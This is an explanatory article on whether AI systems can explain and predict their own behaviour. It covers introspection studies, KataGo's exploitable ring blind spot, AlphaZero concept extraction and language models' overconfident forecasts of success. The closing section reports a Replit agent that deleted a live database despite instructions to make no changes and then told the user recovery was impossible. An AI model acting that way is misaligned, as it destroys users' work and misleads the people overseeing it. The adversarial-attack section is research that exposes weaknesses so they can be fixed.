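`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

`Math.random()` gives a number from 0 up to but not including 1. `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies that number by 10, rounds it down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so it returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma incorrectly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers, typically after tracing each step of the arithmetic correctly.

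The investigator renamed the parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, leaving the calculation the same, and the error fell to 1 answer in 30. Renaming only `max` reduced the error to about 17%, and renaming only `min` reduced it to about 7%, so the error came mainly from the two names together. The names `upper` and `lower` still produced the error 57% of the time. Adding a code comment that stated what each parameter actually did still left the error rate at 73%. Removing the surrounding animation code made no real difference.

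This explanation is good in that it predicts what Gemma will do when the prompt changes. It does not describe the computation inside the network, and Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that it does. They also do not treat the investigator's written explanations as certain, and they score everything against the measured effects of the edits.

The researchers used these measurements to test three tools for reading a model's internal activity. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. Natural-language autoencoders use ordinary prose to describe the activity at a chosen token. Sparse autoencoders split the activity into features that people can label. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change Gemma's behaviour, with or without help from one of the tools.

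None of the three tools helped. Across 1,294 proposed edits, Opus achieved an AUROC of 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. GPT-5.5 did not improve with them either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably worse with two of them. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. Among 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link for only three.

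Sometimes the output was misleading. When a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Opus had been closer to the truth without the autoencoder. The autoencoder's descriptions were full of famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference.

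The same kinds of tool had performed well in earlier tests, where researchers trained a secret or a quirk into a model and asked an auditor to find it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves obvious traces of something absent from the prompt, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt. The result applies only to reading the model's activity. Unlike in the addition study, the researchers did not let the tools alter that activity, because doing so would come too close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict.

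### Learning to predict one's own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results as training data. They showed a model one of its own past conversations and asked it, yes or no, whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. The training carried over to new conversations, including some from a source outside the training data, and to planted hints, which the researchers had not trained on.

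Training helped Qwen3-8B recognise when a user's opinion had changed its verdict. The model judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Users sometimes added their own opinion of the poster, and the model had to say whether its verdict would have been different without that opinion. Before training it always said yes, which made its answers useless. Afterwards it said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and in only 9% of those where it had not. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B always said no before training, and afterwards it still recognised only 11% of the verdicts that the opinion had changed.

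Training models to write out the causes in full gave mixed results. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. This matters to users because an open-ended explanation, unlike a yes-or-no answer, can reveal a cause they had not thought to ask about.

To test for privileged access, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on nearly 24,000 examples about Qwen, and then trained both on the same number about Llama. A model that could draw on inside information should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but neither had this advantage. An outsider with the same data could apparently have learned everything the models learned about themselves in this experiment.

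Li and colleagues had found a clear advantage with the same two models on the hint task. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that it may appear only after a model has learned how the target generally behaves, which takes longer when the behaviour is varied. Another possible reason is that privileged access depends on self-simulation, in which the model reruns the task internally. It should then disappear when the task is too long to rerun. A copy of Qwen can answer a multiple-choice question without its hint in a single step, but it can't easily work out, before saying yes or no, how often a feature would appear across many long replies to an edited prompt. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

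### Self-reports that improve without training

A model can also become better at describing itself without being trained to. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to make choices for 100 fictitious customers, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each customer had five random weights between −100 and 100 for attributes such as noise and price. To score an option, the researchers rescaled each attribute to run from 0 to 1, multiplied it by its weight and added up the results. The option with the higher score was the correct choice. The models saw only the options and the correct choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not guess them from common sense.

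The researchers then used the model's choices to estimate the weight it actually gave each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked it what weights it was using. The correlation between the model's actual weights and the customer's measures how well it learned to choose, and the correlation between its actual and stated weights measures how well it reports.

After 1,000 training steps, Qwen3-32B chose well, with a correlation of 0.82, but reported its weights poorly, with a correlation of 0.25. After 3,000 steps, its choices had improved only slightly, to 0.92, while its reports had improved to 0.83, even though the researchers had never trained it to report its weights. Testing only its choices after 1,000 steps would not have revealed how poor its reports were.

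Atkinson and colleagues traced the change to where the network stored the preferences, which was five or six layers earlier in the later version. They suggest that the parts of the network that put information into words could not use the preferences until training had moved the preferences to an early enough layer. In a further experiment that supports this idea, Qwen3-14B never learned to report accurately when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but it did markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

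They also compared which trained components mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The two sets were more alike in models that reported accurately, with an average similarity of 0.34, than in models that did not, with an average of 0.08. This comparison could eventually help people judge self-reports they can't otherwise check. For now it distinguishes groups but not individual models, because the two groups' ranges overlap.

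The late improvement did not occur in every model. Among the Qwen models trained on all their layers, only the largest showed it, and the 4B and 8B versions ended up with reports that tended to contradict their choices. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to report accurately without the delay. When the researchers let Qwen3-32B reason in writing before it answered, its reports also stayed fairly accurate throughout. The task is also much simpler than most real decisions, because its choices depend on only five weights.

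### What training adds

Most basically, training makes the model's answer depend on the case. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing a planted hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of Li and colleagues' examples, although the true figure was about half. In Karvonen and colleagues' version, it predicted a change nearly every time. Differences in the wording and set-up presumably produced these opposite results. Neither set of predictions distinguished the hints that affected the model's answer from those that did not.

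It is less clear whether training teaches a model facts about itself or gives it a way to examine its own workings. A model could learn that it tends to follow users' opinions the same way it learns the capital of France, and another model could learn that fact about it equally well. Karvonen and colleagues' comparison of Qwen and Llama fits this account. But a stored fact about a model becomes out of date when the model changes.

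In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answers would change without a hint or some other cue, using examples from an earlier version of the model. Its behaviour drifted a little during training, so some of the examples no longer described it correctly. When its old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for multiple-choice hints, 82% for judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals of requests. The model had therefore learned something that was not in the examples.

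The effect persisted even when all the example explanations came from Llama, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of questions. The accuracy of Qwen's explanations fell from 88% to 69%, but they still described Qwen better than they described Llama. The result depended on a penalty that kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones. Without it, the model's behaviour drifted further, and its explanations fitted the old model better than the new one.

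Guo and colleagues regard this as a potentially stronger form of privileged access. They also found that when a change to the model's internal activity shifted its answer, its explanation shifted in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The explanation and the answer therefore seem to share much of their computation.

Self-simulation would account for this too. If a model has learned to answer the question again without the hint and compare the two answers, its reports will keep up with changes in its behaviour. That may be all the introspection needed to tell whether a hint influenced an answer. But it would not have helped Haiku describe its addition, because working out the sum again gives only 95, not the estimate and the table of final digits that produced it. To report those, a model would need access to the steps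 of its computation as well as the result, and none of these experiments has shown a model describing a mechanism of that kind.

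## Go and chess programs that outplay people and cannot say why

Programs built only to play Go or chess do not explain how they work, but they do predict how well they will perform. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, estimates its chance of winning at every move. In one kind of position that amateurs handle easily, this estimate can be above 99% when KataGo is about to lose.

### How the programs play

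In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo's neural network takes in a position and produces two main outputs: a probability for each possible next move, which serves as a list of suggestions, and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search then refines both. It follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not examined, runs the network on that position, and uses the result to update the estimates for the moves that led there. Each repetition is called a "visit", and after hundreds or thousands of them the program plays the move that came out best in the search. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess in much the same way.

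Both programs learn by playing against themselves. Training adjusts the network to bring its suggested moves closer to those the search selected and its estimates of the chance of winning closer to the actual results.

The program's only assessment of itself is its estimate of the chance of winning, which comes without reasons. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), which pairs human commentary on Go games with KataGo's output, lists the program's other outputs as a lead in points, the likely owner of each part of the board, and the sequences of moves it expects. The first two are more detailed forecasts of the same result. The sequences come closest to an explanation, since a player who wonders why a move is bad can look at the reply that punishes it. But each sequence ends in a position that the network rates at, say, 62%, and the output doesn't include the reasons for that rating.

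The estimate is also only the chance of winning if both sides play like KataGo, because the network learned it from games against itself. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match with a two-stone head start. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shin began the deciding game with a 99% chance of winning, yet KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten other professionals who had the same head start. The 99% presumably came from a Go program. It makes sense as a forecast for a game between two equally strong programs, but not for a person playing against one.

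### KataGo's blind spot

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the numbers inside it. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The first version exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass and end the game while behind on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early and trained another opponent.

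The new opponent found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring and loses the game when the ring is captured. With 4,096 search visits per move, which the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits per move, which take over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

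Training the opponent took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed shortly before the capture, often only one move earlier. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo could remain confident many moves after its position was beyond saving. The opponent's network also estimated its own chance of winning, but its estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly. A similar kind of network could therefore avoid such extreme overconfidence in the same games.

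KataGo's bad moves and its false confidence have the same cause. The program chooses moves by comparing estimates of its chance of winning, so if the network overrates a ring, KataGo fails to defend it and also reports that it is winning. Search provides some independent information, and Wang and colleagues found that KataGo evaluated the decisive positions more accurately when it searched more, but the search still relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. KataGo could have this flaw and still be well calibrated over ordinary games, because calibration is an average and such positions are rare in those games.

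Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the opponent's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players used the same strategy against several other leading Go programs.

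Posting as lightvector in the online discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, recalled that people had first noticed the weakness in about 2020 or 2021. He tested other Go programs at the time and found that they shared it. The trained opponent later showed, for the first time, that a player could bring about such positions in nearly every game.

### Attempts to repair it

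In December 2022 Wu began using positions in which the ring strategy was already under way as the starting point for a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original opponent won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

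Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. For the first of these others, they ran nine rounds of training an opponent to beat the latest KataGo and then training KataGo to beat that opponent. For the second, they changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that fails on large rings, so they trained a Go program based on a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

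The researchers trained new opponents against each repaired program, and most of the opponents that succeeded won by attacking rings. The table shows the results of ring attacks at 65,536 visits per move. The first figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary.

| Repaired program | Games lost to a new opponent |
|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 27% |
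| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer program | 78% |

A different opponent played the later version, so the rise from 27% to 56% does not mean that further training made KataGo weaker. The repairs also made attacks harder. One opponent won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

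The transformer result shows that convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore strategies that would expose a shared mistake. They found another weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. An opponent exploiting it won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

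The ring attacks differed in the ring's size and position and in the stones inside it. These differences are minor to a person, and someone who understands the idea can defend against all the attacks. KataGo learned to resist the examples it had trained on without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues point out that a person can easily tell a novice how to defend. Wu could not explain the rule to KataGo and could only give it more examples.

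KataGo has since also moved to transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports that the new networks released in 2026 are significantly stronger and misread complicated fights less often. Nobody seems to have published a test of the ring attack on them. Tseng and colleagues' result with a transformer suggests that the new design alone may not have removed the weakness, although they allowed that a much deeper transformer might. Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory, so that victory doesn't show whether the weakness remains.

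### Getting reasons from outside

One way to get explanations is to train a language model to comment on the moves. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes such a model, which chooses Go moves and explains them. Strong amateur players judged its moves accurate in 96.5% of cases but its explanations correct in only 55.6%. Some explanations were too general to be useful, such as the remark that an opening move was "establishing strong positional influence". Even a correct explanation of why a move is good may not describe what led a program to choose it.

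Another approach is to measure how a program's output changes with the position. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) calculates the "tension" in a position by trying out different moves and recording how KataGo's forecast of territory changes. This gives players information that KataGo does not report, but the information still comes only from its forecasts. To find the ideas behind a program's choices, researchers have to examine the activity inside its network.

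### Finding chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many concepts human players use can be read from its network's activity. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses but people do not.

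They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. The stronger version had presumably learned something late in training that mattered there. For each position, AlphaZero's search had produced a preferred sequence of moves and several worse ones. The researchers recorded the network's activity at each step of each sequence as a long list of numbers, *z*. They then looked for another list of the same length, the concept vector *v*, that would give the preferred sequence a higher score at every step:

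*v* · *z*(preferred) > *v* · *z*(worse)

The score *v* · *z* is the sum of each number in *v* multiplied by the matching number in *z*. Suppose the network had only three units, with activity (2, 5, 1) in the preferred sequence and (2, 3, 1) in a worse one. The vector (0, 1, 0) gives scores of 5 and 3, so it picks out the one unit whose activity differs. In a real network, many vectors can usually satisfy the conditions, so the method chooses one whose entries have the smallest sum, ignoring minus signs. This sets most of the entries to zero and removes irrelevant information. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

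The method produced many vectors, some of which represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers first filtered the vectors by whether their concepts could be taught, which removed 97.6% of them. For each vector, they found other positions that met the same conditions and used them as examples of the concept. They then chose a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the examples. They trained the student on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Students learned more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, so the gain did not come just from copying a stronger player.

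The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran games by AlphaZero and games by human grandmasters through the network and extracted basic activity patterns from each. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reconstructed its vector more accurately than the human patterns did, no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. At these rates, about 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the first filter, and 17 or 18 would pass both. Because the novelty filter compares games, it could also pass an idea that grandmasters know but seldom play.

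### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Each studied three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

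| Grandmaster | Solved before learning | Solved after learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. A few moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a bad trade. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn's move to h6 exposed Black's king; without that move, the sacrifice would leave White in a losing position. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the four new ones.

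The improvement is encouraging, but the study was small. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That figure looks too small, since results this varied imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Even with an error of 0.3, chance alone would not often produce such a gain.

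It is harder to tell what the grandmasters learned, because they may simply have looked more for strange moves after seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely with players who routinely search for non-obvious ideas. The experiment with the AI students had a comparison group that trained on random positions, but the experiment with people did not. A second group of grandmasters who studied equally surprising puzzles from unrelated concepts would have helped separate the two explanations.

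The grandmasters also learned from examples, because the method doesn't produce a statement of the concept. The researchers describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as using threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. That description could fit many good chess plans, and the researchers admit that it may not fully capture the concept and that it is unclear exactly what the puzzles have in common.

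The study therefore recovered some of AlphaZero's knowledge in a form people could apparently use, but it did not establish why AlphaZero chose any particular move. A vector that gives higher scores to preferred sequences may reflect the cause of the preference or only something that accompanies it. The researchers could have tested this by altering the network's activity along the vector and checking whether AlphaZero changed its move. Others have done this with language models, but the researchers do not report such a test.

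The method is also designed to find strengths. A concept passes the first filter only if learning it helps a weaker program play more like AlphaZero, so a weakness that all versions share would not appear. Wang and colleagues did find traces of KataGo's blind spot inside its network. They compared the network's activity in two positions, one with a complete ring and one with a single stone of the ring missing, and found strong differences in a few parts of one layer. Training on ring positions changed the same parts. But they knew which positions to compare only because their opponent had already beaten KataGo with rings.

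## Language models predicting whether they will succeed

Unlike KataGo, which is trained to estimate its chance of winning at every move, a language model usually forecasts its own success only when someone asks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tests whether models can predict success before a task, whether they learn from failures that cost them money, and whether their predictions improve during a task with many steps. The models tested came from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, the newest being GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

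### Forecasts before a task

The first experiment used 1,140 short Python programming tasks. Barkan and colleagues showed a model each task, told it not to solve it, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. The prompt warned that a failure after a prediction of success would be "a very costly mistake". The model attempted the tasks separately. They switched off hidden reasoning because a model that could reason first might solve the task and then report on its solution.

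Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still discriminated better than chance, so their percentages were of some use.

More capable models did not generally make better forecasts. The GPT and Llama families showed no trend in overconfidence. Claude models became steadily less overconfident as their general ability rose, and their discrimination also seemed to improve. Most Claude models still discriminated less well than several GPT and Llama models.

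The models may be able to tell which tasks they will succeed at only because they can tell which tasks are difficult in general. Barkan and colleagues did not check whether one model could have predicted another's results equally well.

### What a wrong forecast costs

Suppose an agent can accept a job that pays $1 if it succeeds and costs $3 if it fails. The agent states a 90% chance of success, but its true chance is 50%.

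Expected profit by its own estimate: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.60 dollars

True expected profit: 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.00 dollar

A job that pays *G* on success and costs *L* on failure is worth taking only if the chance of success is above *L* / (*G* + *L*). If the job pays 1 dollar and costs 3 dollars, that threshold is 75%. An agent that estimates its chance of success at 90% would accept, but if its true chance is 50%, it would lose a dollar per job on average. For a payment of 1 dollar, this agent would risk a penalty of up to 9 dollars, when it should risk no more than 1 dollar.

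In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. Success paid 1 dollar and failure cost 1 dollar, so a contract was worth taking if the chance of success was above 50%. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told whether it had passed. The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that all the original models could solve and 193 that none of them could, and arranged them in 512 sequences so that half the contracts were winnable. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

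GPT 4.1 hardly changed its estimates of its chance of success as failures accumulated, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more with experience, but the larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. At the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was still above 50%.

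With experience, the successful models mostly became stricter about which contracts they accepted, and only slightly better at telling winnable contracts from unwinnable ones. This strictness helped because they could already tell the two apart to some extent, so the contracts they declined were more often unwinnable. A model that accepted half the contracts at random would still earn nothing.

The experiment made learning easier than it would be in most real work. The instructions described failing an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence and told the models to be more careful afterwards. Because the original models had either all solved or all failed each task, predicting success did not require information about how one model's strengths differed from another's.

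### Whether the decisions fit the forecasts

Barkan and colleagues also examined whether the models' decisions made sense given the chances of success they stated. For each level of profit so far, they looked for a cut-off percentage above which the model accepted and below which it declined. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

A cut-off also reveals how a model weighs gains against losses. At the cut-off *p*, accepting and declining must be equally attractive:

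*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

Here *w* is the profit so far and *u*(*w*) is how much the model values having it. The scale is arbitrary, so we can set *u*(0) to 0 and *u*(1) to 1. If a model with no profit yet has a cut-off of 70%, then 0.7 + 0.3 · *u*(−1) = 0, so *u*(−1) is about −2.3. Losing a dollar therefore counts more than twice as much as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk in this way, which helps explain why a small drop in stated confidence could make a model decline many more contracts.

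The researchers conclude that the models decided approximately rationally and that their inflated estimates caused the poor results. The evidence for rationality is weaker than it may appear. Any cut-offs between 0 and 100% produce a *u* that rises with profit, so only the consistency of the cut-offs tested rationality. The models also wrote the percentage before the decision, on the same line, so they may simply have written a decision that matched the number. Either way, a more accurate percentage would probably have led to a better decision.

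### Forecasts during a task

In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 software repairs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. For each repair, a model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each call it estimated its chance of succeeding at the repair. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each problem.

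All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first and then fell below its starting level, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and then slowly on tasks they would fail. Most of the OpenAI models discriminated better as they worked. The researchers allowed hidden reasoning in this experiment, but models that had it did no better than the others.

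Forecasts made during a task are harder to score than forecasts made before it. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that a score pooled over all steps reflects task difficulty and how far the agent has got, as well as foresight. If long attempts usually fail, for example, an agent could score well just by lowering its estimate at every step. Barkan and colleagues largely avoided the effect of length by comparing different tasks at the same step, but the tasks still differed in difficulty.

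### Newer models and underconfidence

Studies from 2026 have found overconfidence in newer models too. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 harder software repairs. A separate copy of the same model made each forecast of success before the work began, partway through, or after seeing the finished code. The table shows the average forecasts.

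| Model | True success rate | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | After finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Three quarters of the way through a task, Opus 4.5 was underconfident by 10 points. Its falling confidence did not help identify failures. Between the first and third checkpoints, its estimated chance of success fell by an average of 46 points on tasks it later solved and 38 points on tasks it later failed.

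Barkan and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the Sonnet models, whose confidence rose as they worked. The difference may not mean that Claude models have become more cautious. The Sonnet models judged their own work while doing it, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used harder tasks and asked a separate copy of the model to look for signs of confusion in unfinished work that wasn't its own.

Seeing a finished solution often made the forecasts worse. In one case, a model gave a request to change a web browser's dark mode a 45% chance of success, because the task depended on knowing the exact name of a setting. After reading a plausible solution, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed. All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work than after it, though with only 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. *Do Language Models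 Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) similarly reports that, on exam-style questions, asking for a model's confidence first and its answer separately reduced overconfidence.

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing copy to search for bugs before giving its estimate, which reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimate fell equally for good and bad solutions, so subtracting a fixed amount would have worked as well. For the other two models, it fell more for bad solutions, which would make the search more useful than subtracting a fixed amount, but these differences were not statistically significant.

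Later in 2026, *Last Step Matters* reported that models' confidence averaged 77% halfway through long tasks, although they succeeded on only 31% of them. By the end, average confidence had fallen only to 65%. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success before they began tasks in a command-line terminal. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Tmax-9B, which is about as small as the Qwen model, overestimated by only 22 to 24 points.

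*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, has more favourable results. It finds that recent models can assess their confidence in their own knowledge and act on it. In these tests, some models act overconfident and others underconfident, and results also differ between factual and reasoning questions.

### Familiar names and missing facts

None of these studies explains how a model arrives at its percentage. Lindsey and colleagues, who studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition, also traced part of the mechanism it uses to make a simpler decision, whether to answer a factual question at all.

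When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it had no definite record of him. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replied "Basketball".

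Lindsey and colleagues then altered these features to test the explanation. When they activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features during the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

The mechanism fails when a model recognizes a name but lacks the fact the user wants. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It also declined, without any suppression, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study.

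A name can become familiar to a model before the model has learned which papers the person wrote. Familiarity is still usually a reasonable guide to knowledge, since a model that has read a lot about someone has probably learned many facts about them. Once Haiku had begun to answer, a well-known paper in Karpathy's field was a sensible guess, but nothing in the reply marked it as a guess.

This explanation is incomplete. The researchers had to change the features much more than they normally vary, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. However, an earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar signals for known and unknown names and showed that they affect a model's behavior. It describes them as a form of self-knowledge, which seems fair because they carry information about what the model can recall, even if they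 are too coarse to distinguish knowing of Karpathy from knowing his papers.

Models could be overconfident about programming for a similar reason if a task looks familiar but contains an unfamiliar difficulty. Barkan and colleagues studied only what the models wrote, so their results can't confirm this.

### People and chatbots after the same task

People are often overconfident too. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four chatbots in five studies, whose tasks included predicting football results and Oscar winners. In the last three studies, participants estimated their total score before and after the task. The table shows the average results for a game of identifying 20 hand-drawn sketches and a quiz with 22 two-choice questions.

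| Task and participant | Predicted score | Actual score | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches: people | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| Sketches: ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Sketches: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Quiz: people | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| Quiz: ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| Quiz: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| Quiz: Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
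| Quiz: Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

Gemini identified fewer than one of the 20 sketches on average, then raised its estimate of its score from 10 to 14. Participants did not learn which of their answers were right during the main round, so they had to judge from the experience of doing the task. In an interview for the Psychonomic Society's *The overconfidence of LLMs*, Daniel Oppenheimer said that people notice whether a question felt easy or hard, and that chatbots appear to lack this feeling. A simpler reason may also be that the chatbots based their totals on the confidence ratings they had given each guess, and those ratings were too high.

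Bittel writes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's news report on the research, that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. The journal paper's results are more mixed. In the sketch game, people's average estimate barely changed, but their individual estimates became more accurate, with the average error falling from 2.95 to 2.36 sketches. In the quiz, people lowered their estimates so far that they thought they had done worse than they would have by guessing, and their estimates became no more accurate. Haiku's estimates became more accurate after the quiz, and again in a second quiz about life at an unnamed university. Sonnet underestimated its score on the first quiz both before and after taking it, but its estimate also became more accurate.

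Over all five studies, the chatbots' estimates of their total scores were not clearly worse than people's. In the 24 comparisons Cash and colleagues made, the chatbots were more accurate in 13, equally accurate in 4 and less accurate in 7. These were free chatbots from 2023 to early 2025, and the human participants were not experts. Barkan and colleagues had no human participants, so their study doesn't show whether a programmer would have predicted success on the same tasks better.

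The two studies also tested different kinds of learning. The models that became more cautious about contracts had been told that their code had failed. In the sketch game and the quizzes, a chatbot had to notice for itself that it was doing badly, which is closer to what an agent faces when nobody checks its work.

### Replit's agent and the deleted database

An agent can also be wrong about what its own tools can do. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an AI agent from the company Replit. SFist (2025) reports that, by Lemkin's account, the agent deleted the live database despite clear instructions to make no changes. It then told him that recovery was impossible.

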